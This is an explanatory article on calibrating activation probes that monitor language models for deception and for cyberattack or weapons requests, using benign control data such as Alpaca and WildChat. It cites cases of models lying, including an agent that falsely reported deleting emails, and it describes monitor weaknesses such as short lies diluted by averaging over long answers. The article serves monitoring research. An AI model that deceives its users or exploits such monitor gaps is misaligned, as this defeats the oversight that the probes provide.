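# Setting decision thresholds for deception and harm probes on benign control data

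## What a probe's score and threshold are

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and outputs a score, which should be high when some target behaviour is present. Researchers build probes to detect when models deceive and when conversations are about cyberattacks or weapons. The monitor flags a case for blocking, closer inspection or human review when its score is above a set threshold. Researchers usually set this threshold by running the probe on benign control data, such as ordinary chat, which they assume to be free of the target behaviour. They pick the threshold that flags a small fixed share of this data, often 1% or 0.1%.

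Probes are attractive mainly because they are cheap, since they reuse numbers that the monitored model has already computed. A developer could instead have a second language model read every conversation, but a comparably capable model might double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes work at Google DeepMind.

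### From activations to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, the activations. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the list. It multiplies every activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

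A fixed S-shaped function, the sigmoid, then maps *z* to a score between 0 and 1. Real probes use far more activations per token, but the arithmetic is the same for a toy model with three. Suppose their values are 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, and the probe's weights are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4 with a constant of −0.5. Then *z* is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, and the sigmoid turns this into a score of about 0.65.

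*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, starts from this formula and applies it at every token, so that the system can react while the model is still writing. Turning many token scores into one score per case requires a rule, called the aggregation. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues test averages the weighted sums over all the tokens of a prompt.

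Researchers train a probe's weights on labelled examples, usually with logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until positive examples tend to score high and negative ones low. For deception, they often instruct a model to be honest in one run and deceptive in another, then train the probe to distinguish the activations from the two runs. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces an earlier deception probe that applies logistic regression to the activations after layer 22 of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. The threshold came from 1,000 control samples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers.

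What the weights measure depends heavily on such choices, so two probes that are both called "deception probes" can respond to rather different things. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variance in their performance to the design of the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The layer, the training data and the aggregation rule all mattered less.

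### Deception probes and harm probes

A harm probe classifies the content of an exchange. Cunningham and colleagues label an exchange positive if it contains harmful content that the model should refuse, focusing on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Kramár and colleagues look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Harmful requests can be hard to identify, since a request to review code for vulnerabilities looks much like a request to exploit them. But the evidence is in the text, so a security expert can label a prompt by reading it. Kramár and colleagues obtained their basic set of attack prompts this way.

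Deception is harder to see in text, because the same sentence can be a lie in one case and an honest mistake in another. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. They give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Training may instead have changed its belief, or taught it to make the claim automatically, without believing anything about it.

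Strategic deception is narrower still. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes errors, hallucinations and false statements made without deceptive intent. They compare borderline cases to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The owner now has a false belief, but the dog may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Labelling a response "strategic" therefore requires a claim about the model's beliefs and goals, which a transcript alone may not support.

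### The four outcomes

An invented example will serve for the remaining definitions. A researcher has 1,000 harmless chats and 100 deceptive answers, and the probe gives each of them one score. At a threshold of 0.7 there are four possible outcomes:

- 60 deceptive answers score above 0.7. These are true positives.
- 40 deceptive answers score at or below it. These are false negatives, or misses.
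- 10 harmless chats score above it. These are false positives, or false alarms.
- 990 harmless chats score at or below it. These are true negatives.

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. The detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of target cases that it flags, here 60 out of 100. Each rate has its own denominator, so neither depends on the ratio of deceptive to harmless cases the researcher collected. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are deceptive, does depend on that ratio. It is 60 out of 70 in this example, but would be far lower in traffic where deception is rare.

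Moving the threshold changes both rates together:

| Threshold | False alarms (of 1,000) | Detected (of 100) | FPR | Detection rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 35 | 0.1% | 35% | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 60 | 1% | 60% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 80 | 5% | 80% | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 90 | 20% | 90% | 0.85 |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of rates that one threshold produces. Plotting all such pairs, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve for a probe that guesses at random follows the diagonal, where both rates are equal, while a good probe's curve rises steeply at the left edge, where the FPR is low.

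The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarizes it in one number. It equals the probability that a random target case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The example contains 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 pairs of target and harmless cases, and connecting the table's operating points with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.92.

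AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it useful for comparing how well detectors rank cases. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) chose it in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* because accuracy would also have depended on a threshold that might suit one detector badly. AUROC is less useful for someone running a monitor. As Gao (2026) puts it in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, an operator deploys a score, an aggregation rule and a threshold, never an AUROC. Most of the area under the ROC curve comes from thresholds that no operator would choose. The part below 1% FPR, where the usual method operates, can contribute at most 0.01 to the total.

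Balanced accuracy is calculated at a single threshold. It is the mean of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases left unflagged, so at a threshold of 0.7 it is the mean of 60% and 99%. Averaging the two rates prevents a monitor from scoring well just because most cases are harmless. A monitor that never flags anything would be right on 1,000 of the 1,100 cases, an ordinary accuracy of 91%, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracies of 0.52 and 0.50, both close to chance, for two earlier detectors on models they had trained to lie. Balanced accuracy also weights the two rates equally, so in the table it peaks at a threshold of 0.5, which raises five times as many false alarms as 0.7 does.

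### Why 0.7 means nothing outside its own probe

A probe's score is usually not a probability, even when it lies between 0 and 1. In the example, only 20 of the 60 cases that score between 0.5 and 0.7 are deceptive. Even scores that matched the true proportions in one dataset would stop matching them in a dataset with a different share of deception.

The scale of the scores is also partly arbitrary. Doubling the toy probe's weights and constant raises the sum for the same token from 0.6 to 1.2, and the score from 0.65 to 0.77. A threshold of 0.7 now flags a token that it didn't flag before. Yet the doubled probe puts all tokens in the same order as the original, so its ROC curve over those tokens is identical, and with a suitably moved threshold it would make the same decisions. Differences in training can stretch or shift the scores of real probes in a similar way, on top of real differences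 in what they detect.

A probe's score can be used for flagging even if it isn't a calibrated probability. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) note in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* that this type of classifier works with either true probabilities or uncalibrated numbers, as long as a higher score means the example is more likely to be positive. Readers therefore learn nothing about the monitor's behaviour from a threshold of 0.7 unless they also know how often it flags a given set of harmless chats, such as 1% of the time.

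### Capping false alarms or minimising cost

There are two basic ways to choose the threshold. One is to cap the FPR and accept the detection rate that results. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, named after a framework for hypothesis testing that is about a century old. It sets an upper limit on one kind of error and makes the other kind as rare as possible within that limit. Gao's version for monitors maximises the detection rate subject to an FPR of at most α. In the table, an α of 1% gives a threshold of 0.7 and 60% detection. Lowering α to 0.1% raises the threshold to 0.9 and reduces detection to 35%.

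The other way is to put a price on each error and minimise the expected total. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, a review of methods for data in which one class is much rarer than the other, set out the general formula. For a monitor it reads:

expected cost per case = (cost of a false alarm) × (share of harmless cases) × FPR + (cost of a miss) × (share of target cases) × (1 − detection rate)

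Suppose a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, so each miss counts as 5 and each false alarm as 1. The totals for the table's four thresholds are then 326, 210, 150 and 250 from top to bottom, so 0.5 is the best of the four. If the two errors are equally bad, the totals are 66, 50, 70 and 210, and 0.7 is best. If the scores were true probabilities, we could calculate the best threshold without a search by dividing the weight of a false alarm by the sum of the two weights. With weights of 1 and 5, that gives about 0.17, well below the table's best threshold of 0.5, which is another sign that the example's scores are not probabilities.

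Kramár and colleagues used a version of the cost-based approach for their cyberattack probes, choosing the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks. Someone has to choose these weights, which Feng and colleagues regard as the main drawback of the approach, because in most applications the costs of errors are unknown and experts cannot easily supply them. Capping the false-alarm rate also requires a judgement, but a simpler one, about how many false alarms are tolerable.

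### Why harmless data are the anchor

The Neyman–Pearson approach can cap either missed detections or false alarms. In Tong and colleagues' cancer diagnosis example, the capped error is the missed cancer, and some healthy patients get needless tests as a result. A monitor's designer could likewise set a threshold that catches 95% of strategic deception and accept the resulting false alarms, but would need a trustworthy sample of strategic deception to find that threshold.

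No such sample exists for the cases that matter most. Cooney and colleagues say the field lacks examples of highly capable misaligned models, and Smith and colleagues argue that it lacks examples anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The substitutes also have problems. A model that plays a deceitful character on request may only be following instructions, and a prompt written to induce a lie may change what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to misbehave, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

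Hopkins and colleagues show how much work a single label takes. They asked a model a question neutrally to record its belief, asked again under pressure, and kept the answers that contradicted that belief as candidate lies. Another model, GPT-5, then reviewed the candidates with full information about the correct answers. This review changed about a quarter of the labels, and the researchers still say they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

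Harmless chats need none of this, because they are plentiful and researchers simply assume that a conversation about recipes or spreadsheets involves no strategic deception. Once the probe's weights are fixed, the scores of harmless chats are also enough to set the threshold under a cap on the FPR. Lowering the threshold can never reduce the true positive rate or the FPR, so the best threshold is the lowest one that keeps the FPR within the cap.

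Deceptive examples are still needed to measure how much deception the monitor catches, and errors in their labels change the result. Suppose 20 of the 40 misses at 0.7 were honest mistakes that the researcher had labelled as lies. Removing them raises the detection rate from 60 out of 100 to 60 out of 80, or 75%. The threshold does not change, because it was set on the 1,000 harmless chats.

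## Which harmless data the threshold is set on

The threshold depends on which harmless chats the researcher uses. In the example, 1,000 harmless chats gave a threshold of 0.7. Suppose the researcher had instead collected 1,000 conversations with novelists, and ten of them scored above 0.9 because the probe gives fiction high scores. A 1% cap on the FPR would then give a threshold of 0.9, and the monitor would catch 35 of the 100 deceptive answers instead of 60, even though the probe and the deceptive answers are the same.

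A result such as "60% detection at 1% FPR" is therefore incomplete until readers know which harmless cases the 1% refers to. Researchers use at least five kinds, and the FPR on each answers a different question:

| Harmless data | Question that the FPR answers |
|---|---|
| Generic public chat | How often does the monitor flag everyday requests? |
| A company's own traffic | How many false alarms should the company expect? |
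| Matched honest responses | Does the probe react to lying, or to situations that invite it? |
| Neutral turns from an agent's runs | How often does the monitor flag routine work with tools? |
| Hard negatives | How often does it flag harmless requests that resemble the target? |

### The Alpaca convention

Deception researchers' practice of setting the threshold at a 1% false positive rate on Alpaca goes back to *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a February 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn. Cooney and colleagues cite its headline result as a detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. The detection rate fell when they corrected an error in the calibration code.

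Cooney and colleagues kept the convention and applied it to three detectors that work differently. One is a probe of the original kind, which averages scores over an answer. Another uses the model's activations while the model answers the follow-up question "did you lie?". The third doesn't use activations, but measures how strongly the model leans towards yes or no on 50 unrelated questions. Its inventors had not found an effective way to calibrate it. Cooney and colleagues set its threshold on Alpaca, as they did for the other two. The procedure works for any detector that outputs a number, which probably explains much of the convention's appeal.

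*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* uses Alpaca more loosely, subtracting each probe's median Alpaca score from all of that probe's scores so that a score of zero is typical of everyday chat for every probe. This makes many probes easier to plot side by side. But the threshold has to go in the highest-scoring 1%, and the median gives no information about those scores.

Alpaca's drawback is its narrow range. It consists mostly of short, self-contained instructions, such as summarising a paragraph or suggesting names for a shop. It has no conversations in which the model is under pressure, plays a character or uses tools. A low FPR on Alpaca is therefore good evidence about similar conversations, but only weak evidence about other kinds.

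### WildChat and company traffic

For harm probes, Anthropic uses WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for their probe and the fine-tuned language models they compare it with so that each refuses 0.1% of WildChat. They can then compare the classifiers by the share of attacks that get through.

They also found that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the other classifiers did. The equal rates on WildChat did not show this difference, which matters to chemists and biologists, because their questions make up too little of general chat to change the average much.

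A company can also calibrate on its own traffic, which gives the most direct estimate of how many alarms to expect. But it must first remove personal information, and outsiders cannot check the result or calibrate a rival monitor on the same conversations. Anthropic's earlier classifiers used harmless examples from outside contractors instead of production data, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Contractors' prompts are easier to vet but may differ from what users write.

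### Ordinary prompts and near misses in the Gemini study

The clearest evidence of how much the choice matters comes from Kramár and colleagues, whose January 2026 study tested probes for cyberattack requests on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured false alarms on four sets of harmless data:

- Ordinary short prompts, drawn from chat and coding traffic and from Gemini's training data.
- Short hard negatives, which security experts selected and labelled. Some ask how a past breach worked, such as the one at the credit agency Equifax in 2017.
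- Multi-turn hard negatives, which are synthetic conversations about security. They imitate attacks that build up over several turns, but never become malicious.
- Long ordinary prompts, each a coding request padded with whole code repositories. They average more than 900,000 tokens.

The researchers set the threshold using only short prompts, both ordinary ones and attacks. They deliberately chose ordinary prompts unrelated to coding for this step, and used only ordinary prompts about coding in the final test.

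Each row below shows one classifier at one fixed setting:

| Classifier | Ordinary prompts | Hard negatives | Multi-turn hard negatives | Long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 11.48% | 1.23% |
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 1.05% | 11.41% | 8.20% | 0.5% |
| Probe using the highest token scores | 1.12% | 6.04% | 9.84% | 82.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted classifier | 0.3% | 14.09% | 19.67% | 0.7% |

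The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments flags harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts, and multi-turn security conversations about sixteen times as often, even though its training data included hard negatives. The gap is not limited to probes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text and gives a verdict, has the lowest false positive rate of the four on ordinary prompts and the highest on both sets of hard negatives.

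The exact rates for hard negatives deserve some caution because the two sets may be small. Kramár and colleagues don't give their sizes, but the selected probe's percentages are consistent with 10 flagged cases out of 149 and 7 out of 61. If those are the true counts, three fewer false alarms would cut the multi-turn rate from 11.48% to 6.56%. Changes that small would still not remove the gap between ordinary prompts and hard negatives.

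How much the gap matters depends on who uses the service. The overall FPR is an average of the rates for each type of harmless prompt, weighted by how common each type is. If 1% of harmless prompts are security questions and the rest are ordinary, the selected probe's overall FPR is 0.01 × 6.71% + 0.99 × 0.7%, or about 0.76%, so the security questions barely raise it. At a security firm where they make up half of all harmless prompts, the overall FPR is 3.7%. An analyst who asks 20 such questions a day would trigger about one false alarm a day, whatever the average for the whole service. Kramár and colleagues accept some of these false alarms, and treat those on hard negatives as the least serious kind of error.

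### Honest answers in tempting situations

For a deception probe, a near miss is an honest answer from a model that had a reason to lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a critique of truth probes, quotes Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' admission that their probe partly depends on whether the scenario relates to deception, not only on whether the response is deceptive.

In an extreme case, a probe might respond only to the scenario, giving a high score whenever the prompt contains a motive for lying. It would flag nothing in Alpaca, which contains no such prompts, and would flag every deceptive answer in a test where a model conceals insider trading. These results would be perfect, but the probe would also flag a model that confessed. Researchers can discover this only by running the probe on honest answers from the same test.

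Cooney and colleagues built such a comparison into their tests of models trained to hide something. One model believes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers ask it 78 questions about gender, which it should answer with a lie, and 80 control questions about things it doesn't know, such as the user's age or hair colour. "I don't know your gender" and "I don't know your age" are almost the same sentence, so a probe that separates them must be reacting to something other than the form of the answer. In one experiment, *Telling FIBS* (2026) similarly ranks lies only against honest answers from the same condition.

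*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) studies attempts to recruit agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) into leaking information. It sets the threshold on one kind of harmless data, control episodes, so that about 5% of calls raise an alarm. It then separately counts alarms on a second kind, episodes where the agent refused to leak. In development, the probe caught most leaking calls and flagged few of the refusing ones, which suggests that it responds to the agent giving in and not merely to the request.

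Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, set their thresholds on neutral turns from agents' runs. Their agents do errands in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, in situations that tempt them to misreport what they did. In one task, an agent used up its query quota without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted all the relevant emails. Everyday chat would be a poor control because it lacks the tool calls and error messages common in agents' transcripts, which might raise a probe's score even without deception.

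Neutral turns still cannot replace honest reports made under pressure, because they lack the temptation to deceive. But honest reports under pressure are harder to obtain. In Zhang and colleagues' test of a probe for false claims, only 295 runs were counted as free of such claims, so a threshold set at a 1% false positive rate per run would have depended on about three runs. Researchers also have to check that the honest answers are honest, a labelling step they can skip when they use Alpaca.

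### Authorship, system prompts and length

Two researchers can set different thresholds from the same harmless questions, because a probe's scores also depend on how each researcher prepares the cases.

Researchers must choose who writes the answers in the control data. Alpaca comes with answers written by an OpenAI model. A researcher can feed these to the monitored model, or use only the instructions and let the monitored model write its own answers, as it will in live use. Some probes may be sensitive to the difference. In one experiment in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), examples in the prompt were used to make a false answer more likely than the true one. The paper's version of one of Goldowsky-Dill's probes ranked true answers above false ones with an AUROC of 0.399, which is worse than guessing. This suggests that the probe's score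 partly depends on how likely a text is under the model. Another model's answers will often be less likely under the monitored model than its own, so a threshold set on ready-made answers could be too high or too low in live use.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment differs from live use in another way, because their probes read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processes transcripts that Gemini models produced. If the neutral turns go through the same process as the deceptive runs, the threshold suits the test. But that threshold applies to a model reading another model's report, so a monitor on the model writing the report would need its own.

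The system prompt also affects how well a probe separates true answers from false ones. Von Klinski and colleagues collected true and false answers to questions such as whether the Earth travels around the Sun. The true answers came from a model told to be a helpful assistant, and the false ones came from the same model playing one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. Most of the earlier probes they tested separated the two well on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. They then placed both answers under the character's system prompt. The AUROC of one Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and that of Cooney's "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The AUROC of a probe trained on pairs of true and false answers under identical prompts barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901.

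The probes that fell had apparently relied in part on the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect two further causes. Under the character's prompt, the true answer is less likely, and it disobeys the instruction to stay in character. All three are problems for a threshold based on Alpaca answers under a default prompt. Businesses that build on a language model routinely give it a name, a role and rules to follow, and any of these could shift the scores of honest answers.

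Prompt length can have the largest effect. In the Gemini study, the probe that relies on the highest token scores flags 1.12% of short ordinary prompts and 82.14% of long ones, because a prompt of 900,000 tokens has far more chances to produce a stray high score. The linear probe that averages over tokens has an FPR of only 0.5% on long prompts, but it misses 99.13% of the attacks hidden in them.

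Calibration cases need the same treatment as live ones. For example, Cooney and colleagues' "did you lie?" probe is applied to the model's answer to a follow-up question, so they also ask that question after each Alpaca answer before setting the threshold.

### Target cases among the "harmless" data

The method assumes that the control data contain none of the target behaviour. Suppose a researcher wants a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% and uses 10,000 supposedly harmless chats, 50 of which actually contain the behaviour. The researcher sets the threshold to flag the 100 highest-scoring chats. If the probe is good enough to rank all 50 hidden cases among those 100, only the other 50 flagged chats are false alarms. The true FPR is then 50 out of 9,950, or about 0.5%, half of what the researcher intended.

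For a less perfect probe the effect is smaller. If α is the intended rate, *c* the share of hidden target cases and *D* the share of these that score above the threshold, then

true FPR = (α − *c* × *D*) / (1 − *c*)

With *D* at 60%, the threshold flags 30 hidden cases and 70 harmless chats, so the true FPR is about 0.7%. This error raises the threshold, so the monitor flags fewer harmless chats but also misses target cases it would have caught at a true FPR of 1%.

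The same contamination limits detection much more when the target is stricter. At 0.1%, the threshold flags only 10 of the 10,000 chats, so at most 10 of the 50 hidden cases (20%) can score above it. If the hidden cases are typical of the target behaviour, the monitor's detection rate cannot be much above 20%, however good the probe is. In general, the ceiling on the detection rate is α divided by *c*.

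For deception probes on Alpaca this is probably a minor worry, because a model has little reason to deceive anyone about a shop's name. It is more serious for harm probes on WildChat, where real users asked whatever they liked and where Anthropic's target is 0.1%. Researchers can reduce the problem by reading the highest-scoring chats, which at a target of 1% means 100 chats out of 10,000.

A researcher who reads an embarrassing false alarm may decide that it was a target case after all and delete it from the control data. Each such deletion lowers the threshold, so the monitor will flag more than the stated 1% of harmless users. Researchers should therefore fix the definition of the target behaviour before anyone looks at the scores.

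### Fiction and role-play

Deception researchers disagree most about whether fiction belongs in the harmless set. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that a probe trained with Goldowsky-Dill's default prompts flagged many innocuous examples in which the model was writing fiction. It also cites Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025), who found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play, and Levy (2024), who concluded that a related detector mainly separated the recall of facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

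In one example from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson and tells it to protect the company's reputation, even if that means leaving things out. An airline executive then asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the default probe flagged the answer. A second probe, whose training prompts described outright lying, classified it as honest. The researchers guess that the default probe treats an honest answer as suspicious when the role calls for a lie.

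On a larger set of questions where models are under pressure to lie about known facts, the default probe's AUROC was 0.374. Honest answers usually scored higher than lies, so flagging high scores would not have worked well at any threshold. A probe trained on prompts about lying under pressure reached 0.697 on the same questions. The fiction examples are individual cases, so they show that these false alarms happen, but not how often they would happen at a threshold that flags 1% of Alpaca.

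Whether an alarm on role-play is a false alarm depends on the definition of deception. Smith and colleagues compare a role-playing model to an actor or a novelist, who says false things but expects the audience to know that they are fictional, so there may be no deceptive intent to detect. Von Klinski and colleagues instead count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its default role, because users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it. When their model plays a Ptolemaic astronomer and says that the Sun circles the Earth, they count an alarm as a success, though it could well be a false alarm under Smith and colleagues' comparison.

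The choice of which data counts as harmless affects the threshold. Suppose 2% of a control set is fiction, and the probe scores all of it higher than anything else in the set. If researchers count fiction as harmless and cap the FPR at 1%, the threshold falls in the middle of the fiction scores, and every false positive in the control set is fiction. If they leave fiction out, they get a lower threshold and a higher detection rate and still report an FPR of 1%, but the monitor will flag all fiction that scores like the fiction they left out.

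### Generic chat or hard negatives

Generic chat is easy to collect in large amounts. Strict targets require this, because at a 0.1% FPR only ten of 10,000 chats score above the threshold. Alpaca and WildChat are public, so different groups can calibrate on the same cases. Most chatbot requests are also more like asking for a recipe than asking for help with a penetration test, so the FPR on generic chat roughly indicates the total number of false alarms.

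One argument for using hard negatives is that false alarms are spread unevenly across users. Security analysts, chemists and novelists get far more of them than the average over all users suggests, and a blocked answer often disrupts their work. Hard negatives also test whether the monitor can distinguish the target behaviour from its subject matter, since a monitor that flagged every mention of hacking could still raise few false alarms on Alpaca.

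The difficulty of hard negatives depends on who writes them. A set with closer near misses could double the FPR of an unchanged monitor, so a 1% cap on hard negatives would not correspond to any particular number of alarms in use. The cap would also let more attacks through. The Gemini study's selected probe already misses 8.58% of short attacks at the threshold where it flags 6.71% of short hard negatives, and reducing those flags to 1% would require a higher threshold.

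Language models and public datasets can make hard negatives easier to obtain and more uniform. Sharma and colleagues list categories of permitted content, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and have a language model generate examples of both. They use these examples to train classifiers, but similar ones could serve as test data. OR-Bench, a public collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, gives different groups a shared set of hard negatives.

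It is better to set the threshold on generic data and separately report the FPR on hard negatives at that same threshold. If that FPR is too high, the developer can raise the threshold or improve the probe, and can see the trade-offs of each. The right generic data depends on where the monitor is used. For a chatbot it is everyday chat, but for a monitor used only on agents it is the neutral turns of their runs. A deception probe also needs a low FPR on matched honest responses before developers can claim that it detects lying, because a probe that only recognises situations that give a model a reason to lie would still have a low FPR on everyday chat and neutral turns.

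## What counts as one case: tokens, answers, conversations and agent runs

The threshold that flags 1% of harmless cases also depends on what counts as one case. A probe scores every token, but a monitor blocks an answer, sends a conversation to a reviewer or stops an agent's run. Suppose 1,000 harmless conversations contain ten answers each, and the monitor flags 100 of the 10,000 answers. The FPR per answer is 1%. The FPR per conversation is 10% if the flagged answers come from 100 different conversations, but 1% if they are all the answers from just ten conversations.

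Researchers therefore have to choose a unit and an aggregation rule before they can calculate a threshold.

### Turning token scores into one score

Most aggregation rules are some kind of average or maximum. To see how they differ, take a probe whose token scores are usually 0, and three invented answers:

- A harmless answer of eight tokens has one stray score of 4.
- A short deceptive answer, also eight tokens long, has four neighbouring scores of 2.
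- A long deceptive answer has the same four scores of 2, but among 400 tokens.

| Rule | Harmless | Short deceptive | Long deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Maximum | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Highest rolling mean over four tokens | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Highest exponential moving average | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Softmax-weighted average | 3.55 | 1.76 | 0.14 |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe uses the mean of its token scores. Cooney and colleagues average over only the tokens in the model's answer, leaving out its reasoning. Averaging limits the effect of one stray score, but it also dilutes a short lie, such as four deceptive tokens in a long answer. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but a single token can then cause a false alarm.

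A rolling mean is a compromise in which the monitor averages the scores in a short window, moves the window along one token at a time and keeps the highest average. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used a window of 40 tokens. The rolling mean is the only rule in the table that scores both deceptive answers above the harmless one, but that is because the window is exactly as long as the lie. A one-token lie with a score of 2 would get a rolling mean of only 0.5.

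The exponential moving average also smooths the scores. At each token the monitor calculates

new average = α × current score + (1 − α) × previous average

and flags the case if this average ever exceeds the threshold. The monitor has to store only one number between tokens. For this reason Cunningham and colleagues use the rule in live operation, although they train their probe with a 16-token rolling mean. A smaller α gives the average a longer memory. The table uses an α of 0.5, at which the stray score still beats the lie. At 0.1 the harmless answer scores 0.40 and both deceptive answers score 0.69.

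Softmax weighting is an average in which a token's weight grows exponentially with its score. Attention weighting instead calculates the weight separately:

case score = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ, where *a*ⱼ = exp(*q*ⱼ) / (exp(*q*₁) + … + exp(*q*ₙ))

Here *v*ⱼ is the score of token *j*, and *q*ⱼ, a second weighted sum of the same activations, determines how much the token counts. The probe learns both sets of weights in training. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares attention weighting with taking the mean and with using only the last token.

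Even aggregation rules with the same name can give different scores. McKenzie and colleagues score every token and then take the highest score. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) aggregates the activations first and then applies the probe's weights. With a linear probe, the order doesn't matter for the mean, but it does for the maximum. Suppose two tokens have activations of (3, 0) and (0, 3), and both weights are 1. Each token scores 3, so the highest score is 3. Taking the highest value in each dimension first gives (3, 3), which scores 6.

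The best rule depends on how the evidence is spread through the text. McKenzie and colleagues looked for conversations where a model's actions could do serious harm, such as those about medical problems. Attention, softmax and mean probes did best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. The maximum did almost as well on one set of medical dialogues, where specific words may have been enough to reveal the stakes.

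A few high-scoring words can also trigger a false alarm, because harmless expert discussions of biology or chemistry often contain the same terms as requests for help with weapons. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by training a probe on the average of its eight highest-scoring 16-token windows. They report that the detection rate at a 1% FPR rose by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes that also work while the model is writing.

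However, the windows overlap in their formula, so one extreme token raises up to 16 of them and could lift all eight by itself. He and colleagues also penalise uneven scores in harmless exchanges, which should make such spikes rarer. The gains were much smaller on general high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens instead of 3,000 and had less precise labels.

### The replication of the Alpaca threshold

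A mismatch between tokens and answers affected the best-known result for deception probes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe averaging the token scores in each Alpaca answer and setting the threshold at the value that 1% of these averages exceed. Their released code instead pooled the token scores from all the answers and took the 99th percentile. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could reproduce the reported performance only by copying this apparent discrepancy. With the threshold set on answer averages, the detection rate on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

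At most 1% of harmless *tokens* score above the pooled threshold. But the monitor applies the threshold to the average score of each whole *answer*, and the share of harmless answers above it may be different.

An invented set of 100 harmless answers shows how the pooled threshold can be too low. Ninety-five of the answers have 100 tokens each, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each answer averages about 0.5. The other five have two tokens each, all scoring above 1, and their averages are 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0.

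The pool contains 9,510 tokens, ten of which come from the short answers. The highest 1% of the pool is about 95 tokens, made up of those ten and the 85 highest-scoring ordinary tokens, so the pooled threshold is about 0.99. All five short answers average more than this, so the monitor flags 5% of harmless answers instead of 1%. The correct threshold is 3.5, which only one answer exceeds. A deceptive answer that averages 2 would raise an alarm at the pooled threshold but not at the correct one.

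When answers are equally long, the pooled threshold can be too high, because averages vary less than single tokens. Suppose every harmless answer has 100 tokens, whose scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The 99th percentile of the token scores is 2.33. The answer averages have a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, so their 99th percentile is 0.23. A monitor that applied the pooled threshold of 2.33 to answer averages would flag almost no harmless answers, but it would also miss deceptive answers that average 1.

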